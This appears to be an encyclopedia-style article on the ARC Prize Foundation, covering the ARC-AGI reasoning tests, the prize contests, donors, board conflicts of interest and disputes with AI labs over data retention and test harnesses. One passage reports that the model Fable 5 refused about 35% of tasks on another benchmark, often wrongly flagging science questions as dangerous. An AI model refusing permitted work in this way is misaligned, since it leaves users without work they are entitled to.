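# The ARC Prize Foundation: its founding, funding and governance

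## How a contest paid for by its founders became a foundation

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests for artificial intelligence (AI), certifies AI models' scores on them, and runs a yearly contest with prize money for programs that do better. The tests are called ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. AGI has several definitions; the foundation uses it to mean a system that can learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Y Combinator, an American startup investor, says in its profile *ARC Prize Foundation* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all used the tests.

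The foundation has three founding leaders. François Chollet, a French software engineer who worked at Google from 2015 to 2024, created Keras, a popular open-source library for building neural networks, and designed the first ARC-AGI test. Mike Knoop co-founded Zapier, a company whose software connects other companies' applications, and was its head of AI. *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* (McKay, 2025) describes Greg Kamradt as a former engineering director at Salesforce. Kamradt helped run the first ARC Prize contest and is now the foundation's president. Y Combinator lists him as a founder, but the foundation's team page lists only Chollet and Knoop as co-founders.

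### The puzzles

A puzzle in the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, usually begins with about three pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) shows a puzzle in which a red shape and a blue shape lie apart in the first grid. In the second grid, the red shape has moved towards the blue one and stopped where they touch. The solver gets no written rule and has to work out from the pairs of grids that red moves until it touches blue, which stays still. The solver then makes the same move in a new grid, where the shapes may lie elsewhere. To build the answer, the solver chooses the grid's height and width (up to 30 by 30) and fills each cell with one of ten colours. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet allowed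 three attempts, with no feedback beyond right or wrong, and a system's score is the share of puzzles it solves.

Chollet designed 1,000 of these puzzles by hand (Mitchell, 2021, *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*). Each has its own rule, so a solver cannot reuse the answer to one on another. They require no language and no knowledge of the world beyond concepts that Chollet considered nearly innate, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He published 800 and kept the other 200 back so that nobody could prepare a program for them.

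The puzzles grew out of Chollet's complaint about how AI researchers evaluated their systems. Researchers tended to compare machines with people at a single task, often a board game or a video game. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning things. The same inference fails for a program, because its developers can "buy" the skill, in Chollet's word, by building in the knowledge it needs or supplying unlimited practice games. Chollet wanted a test on which practice would help little, so that a high score would be evidence of learning on the spot.

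### Small contests, 2020 to 2023

Chollet suspected that existing methods would do badly, and in 2020 he tested this with a three-month contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts programming competitions. The contest offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, according to the foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning program worked by brute force, trying combinations of small, hand-written grid operations and searching for a sequence that turned the first grid of each example into the second.

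Lab42, an AI institute that opened in Davos, Switzerland, in July 2022, ran the next two contests under the name ARCathon, each with $100,000 in prizes. According to the foundation's timeline, 118 teams from 47 countries took part in 2022 and more than 265 teams from 65 countries in 2023. Michael Hodel, a student at ETH Zurich, won the 2022 contest. Two teams, one of them MindsAI, shared first place in 2023.

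By 2023, three years of work had added at most a few points to the 31% that the two best entries from 2020 could solve together. Lab42 and Hodel pushed the record past 30% by combining existing programs, as the Davoser Zeitung's *Lab42* (2023) reported. The foundation's timeline gives a top score of 30% for 2023, while its other publications give 33% or 34%; MindsAI may have kept improving its program after the prize-giving.

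### The first ARC Prize

Knoop thought the test deserved far more attention than it was getting. In early 2024 he messaged Kamradt, who had once interviewed him about Zapier's use of AI, to ask for help with a $1 million contest. Kamradt tells the story in *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me to run a $1M AI competition* (2024). Bryan Landers, who designed the website, was also on the four-person team. They modeled the contest on the Scroll Prize, an earlier cash contest by the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

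ARC Prize 2024 opened on 11 June with more than $1 million on offer. The largest part was a Grand Prize of $600,000 for a program that solved 85% of the hidden puzzles. Entries had to run within 12 hours on one graphics chip with no internet connection. The internet ban ruled out commercial models such as GPT-4, which run on their makers' servers. Winners also had to publish their code.

The 85% target was poorly supported. Researchers at New York University had found that people recruited online solved about 84% of a sample of the easier, published puzzles. The organisers at first presented 85% as the human average on a harder set, though nobody had tested people on it. A day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) corrected the error on its website and called the target "somewhat arbitrary".

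The same post gives the plainest explanation of the prize money. Its writer, almost certainly Knoop because the post refers to Chollet in the third person, had "personally put $1M into the prize pool". Critics had objected that $1 million was very little for a discovery that might lead to AGI. Knoop replied that the money was meant to draw attention. He thought more researchers would try new ideas if they knew how badly AI did on these puzzles, and that the rule about publishing code would offset the secrecy of the large AI companies.

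The contest succeeded in drawing attention to the test. Until that summer most people in AI "barely knew of or paid attention to this challenge", wrote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024). She was less pleased that Knoop and Chollet had changed the test's name from ARC to ARC-AGI. *ARC Prize 2024*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), reports that 1,430 teams had entered by the time the contest closed on 10 November, and that the best score had risen from 33% to 55.5%. That was still far below the score needed for the Grand Prize. MindsAI held the top score but chose not to publish its code, so first place went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%. Much of the gain came from test-time training, in which a program makes many variations of the examples in the puzzle it is solving and retrains a language model on them before answering.

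Knoop and Chollet had launched the contest with the slogan that progress toward AGI had stalled, and their main evidence was that scores had stayed flat. A rise of 22 points in five months makes that evidence look weaker. The earlier scores seem to have stayed flat partly because few people were trying, and the 2024 rules also gave programs more than twice the running time on a faster chip.

### OpenAI's o3

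The test became famous because of a result from outside the contest. ARC Prize kept a second leaderboard for models that need the internet, with a spending limit of $10,000 and a separate set of 100 unpublished puzzles. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% on that set, and o1-preview, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 18%. On 20 December 2024 Chollet announced in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a new OpenAI model called o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power.

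Kamradt presented the scores that day with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mark Chen, its head of research, in the last livestream of the company's "12 Days of OpenAI" series.

o3's scores were expensive to produce. The model made six attempts at each puzzle at the lower setting and 1,024 at the higher one. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so every dollar figure is an estimate, made by multiplying the amount of text it produced by the price of a comparable model. ARC Prize has revised its estimates twice. It now puts the lower setting at $2,680 for the 100 puzzles, or about $26 each, and the higher at $456,000, or $4,560 each. People had solved such puzzles for ARC Prize at roughly $5 each. The current table still has at least one figure from an earlier revision. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded an original estimate of $6,677 for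 a run on 400 published puzzles. The table now gives ten times that, but at the price ARC Prize says it uses, the run would cost about $8,900.

Two facts make the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the published training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. OpenAI also confirmed that the o3 it released to the public in April 2025 was a different model from the one Kamradt's team had tested. Neither fact is enough to explain the jump from 5% to 75.7% within a year. Other developers could train on the same published puzzles, and contest entrants routinely did.

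o3's score of 87.5% was above the Grand Prize mark, but it could not win the prize because it was not open-source and could not run offline within the contest's limits. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but said in the same post that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

### The announcement of January 2025

Knoop and Chollet had the idea of a foundation before o3's success. On 6 December, two weeks before the livestream, ARC Prize (2024) announced the contest's winners and a plan to turn the project into "a durable foundation" that would keep making new tests.

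A foundation was needed largely because the old test was wearing out, and replacing such tests is continuing work that requires paid staff. The contest's hidden set had only 100 puzzles, unchanged since 2019. Contestants had by then scored programs against it some 10,000 times, so the scores alone might have taught them something about its contents. Teams in 2020 had also solved 49% of the puzzles between them with brute-force programs, which meant that about half the set was of little use for measuring general intelligence.

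*ARC Prize Foundation – a North Star for AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) announced the foundation on 8 January 2025. In a foreword, Knoop and Chollet wrote that they alone had funded the project so far, and that they were "growing ARC Prize into a proper non-profit foundation" to carry the work further. They added that, after the o3 test, nearly everyone in tech had heard of the once obscure benchmark. Kamradt, who until then had co-led the contest with Landers, became president and joined Knoop and Chollet on the board. Kamradt's stated ambition was to make ARC-AGI a standard for universities, policymakers and industry. Such a standard is easier to accept from a nonprofit than from two private backers, though the founders did not make this argument.

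The contest began in June 2024, and its organisers announced the foundation in January 2025. Later accounts blur these dates. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the ARC Prize Foundation launched the 2024 contest, but the contest's home page that autumn named Knoop and Chollet as hosts and Lab42 and Infinite Monkey as presenters. The foundation's own timeline has ARC Prize growing into a foundation in 2025. However, a nonprofit of some kind existed from the start. The post of 12 June 2024 describes "ARC Prize Inc." as one, and Kamradt wrote that October that he had joined a nonprofit. The changes in January 2025 were a new name, a president, a larger board and the intention to raise money from other people.

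McKay reported that the foundation would become a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, and would start raising funds the same month. Donors to a 501(c)(3) can deduct their gifts from taxable income. A US company can incorporate as a nonprofit before the tax authorities recognise it as a charity, which would explain how the organisation was already a nonprofit in 2024. The founders also planned to release ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, early in the year, together with a new contest. Chollet expected o3 to score under 30% on it even with heavy computing, and a smart person to score over 95%. Work had already begun on a third version, which would drop the grid-pair format.

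In mid-January, Chollet and Knoop also started an AI research company, Ndea (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The foundation opened donations to the public on 24 February and released ARC-AGI-2 a month later.

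## Who gave the money and what it pays for

Knoop and Chollet paid for everything in 2024, but it is unclear how much they spent. Most of Knoop's $1 million stayed in the prize pool because nobody won the Grand Prize. The project had other costs, including a tour of 14 university AI programmes. ARC Prize credited the work to a "small, self-funded team" in its review of the year. Knoop and Chollet gave their time for free.

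### The donors

By March 2026, about a year after the foundation opened donations to the public, its donation page, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, had 27 entries. The 26 with amounts total $713,500.

| Amount | Donors |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | Google |
| $50,000 each | Tyler Cowen, Dharmesh Shah, Schmidt Sciences, Tim Shi, Kevin Novak, Andy Fang, Glaive AI |
| $30,000 | Vercel |
| $25,000 each | Cortical Ventures, Nous Research, Laude Institute, Aaron Levie, Rob Frohwein, Christoph Janz |
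| $20,000 | Zico Kolter |
| $15,000 | Bryan Helmig |
| $10,000 each | Prime Intellect, Snorkel |
| $5,000 each | Extropic, Logan Kilpatrick, Patrick McKenzie, Lenny Rachitsky, Shariq Hashme |
| $2,500 | Anonymous |
| $1,000 | Jeremy Jones |
| Undisclosed | a16z |

Named individuals gave $381,000, a little over half. Many of them founded technology companies. Shah co-founded HubSpot, Fang co-founded DoorDash, Levie co-founded Box, and Helmig started Zapier with Knoop. Kilpatrick works on AI products at Google and gave separately from the company. Cowen is an economist who also runs Emergent Ventures, a grant programme. Emergent Ventures gave Kamradt a grant for "measuring AI progress" in March 2025, which may be the $50,000 listed under Cowen's name. Schmidt Sciences is the science charity of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt. The venture capital firm a16z, which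 kept its amount private, had co-hosted the last event of the 2024 university tour.

The entries have no dates, but the gifts probably all came after the foundation's announcement in January 2025.

ARC Prize (2025) announced on 4 November that five AI labs were sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3, the version of the test made up of games with no stated rules or goal. The announcement showed the labs' logos but didn't name them in the text. They were probably Ndea, xAI, Google, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, the only five companies among the supporters on ARC Prize's homepage in the following weeks. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and Prime Intellect and Nous Research are smaller companies that work on openly available models. If that list is right, the foundation's "first external donations" from AI labs included one from Ndea, its founders' own company.

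Three of the five sponsors appear on the March 2026 list, with donations totaling $135,000. Ndea and xAI are missing, four months after the announcement. According to the foundation's testing policy, which has since been updated, the donation page names all donors, so the March list was either out of date or left out two sponsors whose money had not yet arrived.

Both companies' contributions were much larger than anything on that list. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for AI developers, put them at $2 million from Ndea and $1 million from xAI in a profile of ARC Prize last checked on 27 August 2026. These figures are second-hand, and the profile does not give dates for the contributions or specify whether they were cash or included computing credits.

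Adding them to the March list gives a total of $3,713,500, of which Ndea would account for 54%, xAI for 27% and everyone else for 19%. Google's share would fall from 14% to under 3%. These percentages are rough, since a16z's gift is missing and others may have given since March. They also leave out what the founders spent before 2025. Including Knoop's original $1 million would raise the share from the founders and their company to about 64%. The foundation was meant to widen the project's support beyond Knoop and Chollet, and it has, but most of the known money still comes from them or their company.

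Some support is hard to quantify. The foundation accepts credits for using AI models and computers, including from the labs whose models it tests. It promises in its policy to disclose such gifts, but the March list includes only sums of money. Small donors can also give through ARC Prize's page on the fundraising site Every.org, where the charity Edward Charles Foundation acts as host. The page lists a few donors but not the amounts they gave.

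It is also unclear whether Y Combinator gave money. Its profile of ARC Prize places the foundation in the Winter 2026 batch, a group of young organisations that Y Combinator advises for a few months. Y Combinator normally invests in exchange for shares, but a nonprofit has none to sell, so any money would have to be a donation. The profile mentions no donation, and Y Combinator is not on the March donor list. Y Combinator did host the launch of ARC-AGI-3 at its San Francisco headquarters on 25 March 2026, which included a conversation between Chollet and Sam Altman.

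### What the money buys

The foundation publishes no accounts or budget, so outsiders cannot tell how it divides its money. It committed the five labs' donations to three uses, all connected with ARC-AGI-3: more games of higher quality; software, including an interface through which programs could play the games and an engine for running them offline; and outreach to encourage researchers to use the test. Prize money was not among these uses. The foundation said that the donations would not affect its scoring.

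Making the games takes a lot of labour. Chollet designed the first 1,000 puzzles alone. ARC-AGI-3 has hundreds of games with thousands of levels, and a team of game designers made each game by hand, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The expense recurs because the foundation releases a new version of the test roughly once a year to deal with possible leaks. To test a commercial model, it has to send unpublished tasks to the company that runs the model, and some may leak despite agreements that the company will not keep the data.

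New tasks then need testing on people, because the tests are supposed to be easy for humans as well as hard for AI. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each task within the permitted attempts. The foundation has since collected human results for ARC-AGI-3.

Testing AI models has become expensive too. The foundation often tests a model at several settings, each of which needs its own run. Its policy sets a $10,000 limit for each run on the semi-private tasks, which are unpublished but shown to outside models. Yet ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a cost of $26,000 for one result on those tasks in September 2026. The policy page links to that result, so the limit seems either to have exceptions or to be out of date. The foundation may have paid less than $26,000, because it calculates costs from the model maker's retail prices and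 donated credits could have covered some or all of the bill.

A smaller fund repays independent researchers up to $2,500 of the computing costs if the foundation chooses to reproduce a high score from an open-source program they wrote.

Salaries are probably one of the larger expenses. Y Combinator lists a team of four and two job openings, each at $150,000 to $250,000 a year. Four people paid within that range would cost $600,000 to $1 million a year before taxes and benefits, though the current staff may earn less. The donations on the March 2026 donor list would together cover about a year of salaries at that level, leaving little or nothing for game designers, human testers or prizes.

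Some companies give help to contestants instead of money to the foundation. ARC Prize's *Community Partners* describes offers of computing credits, model access and software tools for teams in the contest, and names Lambda, which rents out graphics chips.

The contest also uses a lot of computing on Kaggle, which Google owns. In the 2025 rules, ARC Prize valued the computing available to contestants at about $50, apparently per entry. Teams made 15,154 entries that year, according to ARC Prize's analysis of the results. If every entry had used its full allowance, the computing would have been worth about $760,000, more than all the donations on the March list. Many entries must have used less, and it is unclear whether Kaggle absorbed the cost or charged for it.

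### Prizes offered and prizes paid

The advertised prize pools are much larger than the sums winners have received. Most of the difference comes from prizes that the organisers pay only if an entry reaches a set score.

| Contest | Offered | Largest conditional prize | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over $1 million | $600,000 for 85% on ARC-AGI-1 | About $125,000 |
| 2025 | $1 million | $700,000 for 85% on ARC-AGI-2 | At least $125,000 |
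| 2026 | $2 million | $700,000 for 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | Nearly $1 million |

In 2024 the organisers paid $75,000 for three research papers and $50,000 to the five highest-scoring teams. They did not award the $600,000 Grand Prize, and at least another $275,000 of the advertised pool does not appear among the awards.

Such a remainder can come from unclaimed prizes, as in the 2025 contest. The organisers offered a $700,000 Grand Prize, $75,000 for papers and $50,000 for top scores, and set aside $175,000 for prizes they might announce later. (The foundation's timeline gives the pool as "more than $725K", which seems to leave some of this out.) No team came near the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. ARC Prize's list of winners includes $25,000 for the highest score and $50,000 for the best paper, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau. The organisers liked the papers enough to add five runners-up to the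 paper awards, so the total paid was probably somewhat above $125,000.

In both years the contest paid more for papers than for scores. This fits its stated purpose of encouraging new ideas, since a team can raise its score by refining a well-known method.

The three yearly prize pools add up to about $4 million, but that total may include the same money more than once because an unclaimed Grand Prize carries over to the next contest. Winners have received about $1.25 million, most of it in 2026.

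The 2026 contest had three tracks. The ARC-AGI-3 track offered $850,000 and the ARC-AGI-2 track $700,000, which leaves about $450,000 of the total for papers. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, $700,000 of the ARC-AGI-3 money depended on a perfect score. The organisers guaranteed the other $150,000, half for the best final scores and half for teams that published their code at two points during the contest. At the first of those points, ARC Prize split $37,500 among three entries.

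For ARC-AGI-2's last year in the contest, the organisers dropped the usual score requirement for most of the prize money and promised to award the Grand Prize whatever the scores. An early version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered up to $425,000 to the top scorer, smaller sums to four other teams, and a $200,000 bonus for reaching 85%. The later version cut first place to $75,000 and spread $275,000 across eight places. Another $275,000, now called the Grand Prize, would go to the best written account of a solution, judged on more than accuracy. The bonus fell to $150,000.

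The results came out on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the organisers awarded nearly $1 million and that the $700,000 prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won about $450,000. That included $350,000 for first place in the ARC-AGI-2 track and, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), the Grand Prize.

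Four teams passed 85% and shared the $150,000 bonus, although the contest page had promised it to the first team to reach that score. ARC Prize's general rules allowed this because they let its legal entity, ARC Prize Inc., award prizes at its "sole discretion" and give more or fewer than it advertised. That discretion may also explain why about $300,000 of the 2026 pool is in neither the reported awards nor the unclaimed prize.

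It is unclear who guaranteed the prize money after 2024. When the 2026 contest opened on 25 March, its $2 million pool was nearly three times the total on that month's donor list. The unwon prize from 2025 would have supplied up to $700,000. The founders or Ndea probably guaranteed much of the rest, because Knoop had paid for the first pool and Ndea is the largest known donor. Ndea's $2 million equals the 2026 pool, but that may be a coincidence.

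### A comparison of scale

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and runs its own tests of AI models, has far more money than the ARC Prize Foundation. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026. That is about six times all known funding for the ARC Prize Foundation since it began fundraising, including contributions from Ndea and xAI. Epoch AI also does a wider range of work, such as tracking data centres and advising governments, so it does not necessarily spend six times as much on testing models.

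Epoch AI's funding page is more informative than the ARC Prize Foundation's. It gives the month and amount of nearly every large donation, often with its purpose, and lists paid work for AI companies separately. It leaves out donations below $70,000. With the same cutoff, the foundation's March 2026 list would have included only Google's donation.

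## Who controls the foundation and what protects its testing

The foundation's finances are hard to follow partly because another charity handles at least some of its donations. In November 2026, ARC Prize's page on Every.org still listed the Edward Charles Foundation, of Beverly Hills, California, as its host. That charity mainly hosts other people's projects, and Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Edward Charles Foundation* puts the number at 60.

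### Legal form

This arrangement is usually called fiscal sponsorship. A registered charity accepts donations for a project that often has no charity status of its own, so the gifts are still tax-deductible. The sponsor must ensure the money serves a charitable purpose. In *ECF PITCHDECK*, a presentation for possible clients, the Edward Charles Foundation offers to get a project running in less than a week, whereas official approval of a new charity can take 18 months. It lists a fee of 10% of the first $250,000, 5% of the next $750,000 and 4% beyond that, plus a start-up charge. If every donation on the March 2026 list passed through the charity at those rates, it would have kept about $48,000.

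A sponsor's control over a project depends on the type of agreement, and the Edward Charles Foundation offers two. Under "Model A", the project is legally part of the sponsor, whose board makes all final decisions. Under "Model C", the project is a separate organisation with its own board, and the sponsor passes donations to it as grants. Kindora's *Model C*, a directory entry, describes this second type as open to an independent entity whose project the Edward Charles Foundation has approved in advance.

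ARC Prize probably has a Model C agreement, because there is a separate company, ARC Prize, Inc., which is named in the copyright notice on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* and awards the contest prizes. Under such an agreement, the Edward Charles Foundation could refuse to pass on money for a non-charitable use, but it would have no say over the tests, the staff or the scores.

The foundation does not seem to have obtained its own charity status, although McKay reported in January 2025 that it would. Charity Navigator lists the foundation's host, the Edward Charles Foundation, as a 501(c)(3), but a search of the charity registers under ARC Prize's name finds no entry. A recent approval might not show up yet.

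American charities file a public tax return each year showing their income, spending and senior staff pay. ProPublica's *Edward Charles Foundation* covers the host's returns, including one from June 2025, but these describe the host as a whole. Under Model C, the host's return should list any large grant to ARC Prize, Inc., but not how ARC Prize spent it.

### The board and Ndea

The foundation's three directors are Chollet, Knoop and Kamradt. ARC Prize's *A North Star for AGI* lists five other team members and no director from outside the project. If the board decides by majority, as most boards do, Chollet and Knoop can outvote Kamradt.

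François Chollet and Mike Knoop also founded Ndea, which is trying to build AGI and is the foundation's largest reported donor. The foundation says AGI will take more than scaling up existing models, and Ndea is pursuing a different approach. A test on which the big labs' models do badly therefore helps Ndea make its case to investors and recruits. This conflict of interest gives outsiders a reason to want someone else to check the tests, though it doesn't show that the foundation's view is insincere, since Chollet held that view years before he had a company that could profit from it.

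ARC Prize's testing policy requires directors and staff to disclose any shares in a lab whose models the foundation tests, and any job or advisory role there. They must then recuse themselves from decisions about testing that lab or publishing its results.

The rule misses most of the problem, because the foundation tests Ndea's competitors and Ndea's founders can still take part in decisions about them. The foundation does not seem to have tested an Ndea model, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists none among the models released between June and November 2026. Kamradt thanked both founders for reviewing his September 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it was published. They don't appear to have made it harsher, since ARC Prize called the model "a noticeable step-function change" in capabilities. If Ndea submitted a model, Kamradt alone would be left to judge his fellow directors' company.

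A second gap is in the foundation's promise that no sponsor, however much it gives, will see unpublished tasks or the designs of future tests. Ndea is a sponsor, and its co-founder Chollet created the tests and sits on the board that oversees them. The foundation can keep the tasks from Ndea's other employees, but it cannot keep Chollet from knowing what the next test will measure. That knowledge would give Ndea an advantage if it ever sought a score. Adding directors with no tie to Ndea would do more to address both gaps than recusal can.

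### Donors whose models it tests

The other conflict of interest is that the foundation tests its donors' models. It tests models from Google, which is on its donor list, and from xAI, which contributed according to a profile of ARC Prize. When ARC Prize announced its first five lab sponsors in November 2025, it said all of them had accepted its standard testing policy.

Under that policy, giving the foundation money or free computing does not give anyone a say in what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. If a lab provides a model before release, the foundation publishes the results within 30 days of the release. If the model is already released, the foundation publishes within 30 days of finishing its tests. Sponsors cannot ask for a longer delay.

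In March 2026, ARC Prize told donors on its donation page that some of them might join advisory groups, "contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria", and that "significant contributors" might be invited to join the board or take an advisory role. This seems to conflict with the policy, which rules out special influence for sponsors over the development of the tests. The offer may be only fundraising language, and no outside donor appears on the board. But if Google did get a seat, the recusal rule would bar its director only from decisions about Google's models, so the director could still take part in decisions about OpenAI's.

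The published scores so far show no sign that donors get better treatment. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 2.11% on ARC-AGI-3 in August 2026, weeks after an Anthropic model reached 30%, and the foundation published the result. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models set the records that summer, were not on the March donor list or named as supporters on the foundation's homepage in late 2025.

### Hidden tasks and certified scores

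The foundation has better protection against cheating by the labs than against its own possible bias. It guards against cheating mainly by keeping most of the tasks it uses for scoring unpublished. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks for testing commercial models and 120 private tasks for the final contest scores. ARC Prize describes the private set as "theoretically free from leakage" because contest entries run offline and very few people have access to the tasks.

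The semi-private tasks are more exposed, because the foundation has to send them to the labs. All labs must first agree not to keep copies, but the foundation cannot directly check that they comply.

The foundation also compares each model's scores on published and semi-private tasks. A lab can train on the published tasks, so its model may score higher on them than on tasks it wasn't trained on. If that gap shrinks from one model to the next, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

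This check gets weaker as models improve, because a model that solves nearly every task leaves almost no gap to measure. By November 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The check is also harder to interpret for ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation considers the published games harder than the semi-private ones and expects models to score higher on the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, instead scored 13.3% on the published games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

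The foundation started a certification programme, ARC Prize Verified, in November 2025 because companies had begun to advertise their own ARC-AGI scores at product launches and in fundraising, and each chose its own tasks and prompts. Now only a score that the foundation has measured on its hidden tasks earns a badge and a place on the official leaderboard.

The foundation decides which models to test. To qualify, a commercial provider normally needs revenue of more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many paying customers has less reason to tune its model to one test. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences between models mean little.

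Outsiders can check part of the testing. The foundation publishes its testing software and recordings of the games that models play, and anyone can repeat a test on the published tasks. But outsiders have to trust the foundation's results on the semi-private tasks, which produce the official scores.

### The academic panel

The panel was meant to provide the missing outside check. When it launched in November 2025, it had four members: the psychologist Todd Gureckis of New York University, and the computer scientists Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia. The foundation said they would oversee its testing on hidden tasks, audit its methods and help write public guidance on honest testing. It expected to add more members soon.

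A year later the panel had shrunk to Gureckis, Mitchell and Misra. The current policy doesn't say why Van den Broeck is no longer listed. It describes the panel's work as "a high-level review" of the policy and approach, without a check of each result. No audit or guidance by the panel seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell what it has examined or whether it found anything wrong. The members may have given useful advice in private, and Mitchell, at least, is willing to criticise the founders, as she did over the test's name in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*.

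The panel also has no power to decide. The board chooses which claims by independent researchers to verify and asks the panel for a second opinion "when needed". If the foundation suspects cheating, the board recommends a penalty after hearing the panel's advice. Penalties range from removal of a score to a permanent ban.

### Fable 5 and the data-retention rule

Two disputes with labs in 2026 strained these rules. The first began in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on terms that required the company to retain data from users' requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms. The foundation said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

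Other testers also had trouble with Fable 5, but for a different reason. On the Agents' Last Exam test, it refused about 35% of the tasks, often because it wrongly flagged science questions as dangerous, and an older Anthropic model took over partway through.

The foundation later got at least some of its results, and its results page now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but no score for ARC-AGI-3. It does not seem to have explained what changed. Anthropic may have made an exception to its terms, or the foundation may have decided that the risk was acceptable for the older tasks but not for the newest. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cited ARC Prize for a score of around 20% on ARC-AGI-3 by "Fable-class" models, so there may have been some kind of test that did not lead to a certified score.

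The blank alone is weak evidence, since Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, two later Anthropic models, also have one. In any case, the dispute did not last. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports certified scores on all three tests for a model that Anthropic released on 24 July, and Fable 5.2 had certified scores on all three in November.

The foundation kept to its rule here even though a leaderboard without the newest leading model is less useful and gets less attention. Anthropic was not a listed donor, though, so the case does not show how firm the foundation would be with a lab that funds part of its work.

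### GPT-5.6 Sol and the choice of harness

The second dispute was about whether the official test was fair. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays a game through a long series of separate requests. In each request, the harness sends the current screen as text, and the model reasons about it and returns a move. The only information the model has from earlier requests is what the harness sends back to it, so the choice of harness can matter a great deal.

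Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders complained about the benchmark's official harness in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% puzzled them because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They found two likely causes for the low score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it with a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model lost track of what it had done early in the game.

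Bigio and Sanders replaced both features with settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised older material instead of deleting it. On the published games the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one sixth as much text. (Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many moves a model needs compared with people.)

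The tripling is a fair comparison because both scores come from the same games, but comparing 38.3% with the official 7.8% is unfair because the official score comes from the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* made a similar mistake when it ranked the 38.3% above Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, a certified result from a different harness. OpenAI ran the experiment itself, and the foundation did not certify it.

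ARC Prize first defended its approach, saying that a standard harness without any company's special features kept comparisons fair. Chollet then softened this position, ruling out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of it but accepting general settings open to every customer. He admitted that this created "a potential parity issue" between companies but thought it tolerable if the foundation reported settings and costs clearly. He also said there had already been "a lot of back and forth" with OpenAI about how to test its models.

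The foundation had good reason to set some limit on harnesses. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that has a model write out each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% on the published games. That score is uncertified, and it is somewhat inflated because the researchers replayed games the model had done poorly on at a higher setting and kept the better score. Still, unlike storing a model's own reasoning, a harness like this supplies a method for working out the rules, which is much of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure.

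The official harness also differed between models. Around the start of June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes from one move to the next. The foundation did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. The leaderboard was therefore mixing results from two sets of instructions before OpenAI complained.

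On 3 September the foundation announced that it would report two scores, one from a standard harness and one from a provider adapter. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model keep any notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the company's own features for storing reasoning and summarising long conversations. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to have both scores reported, on the semi-private games. "Effort" here is the setting for how much the model reasons, and costs are rounded to the nearest $1,000.

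| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
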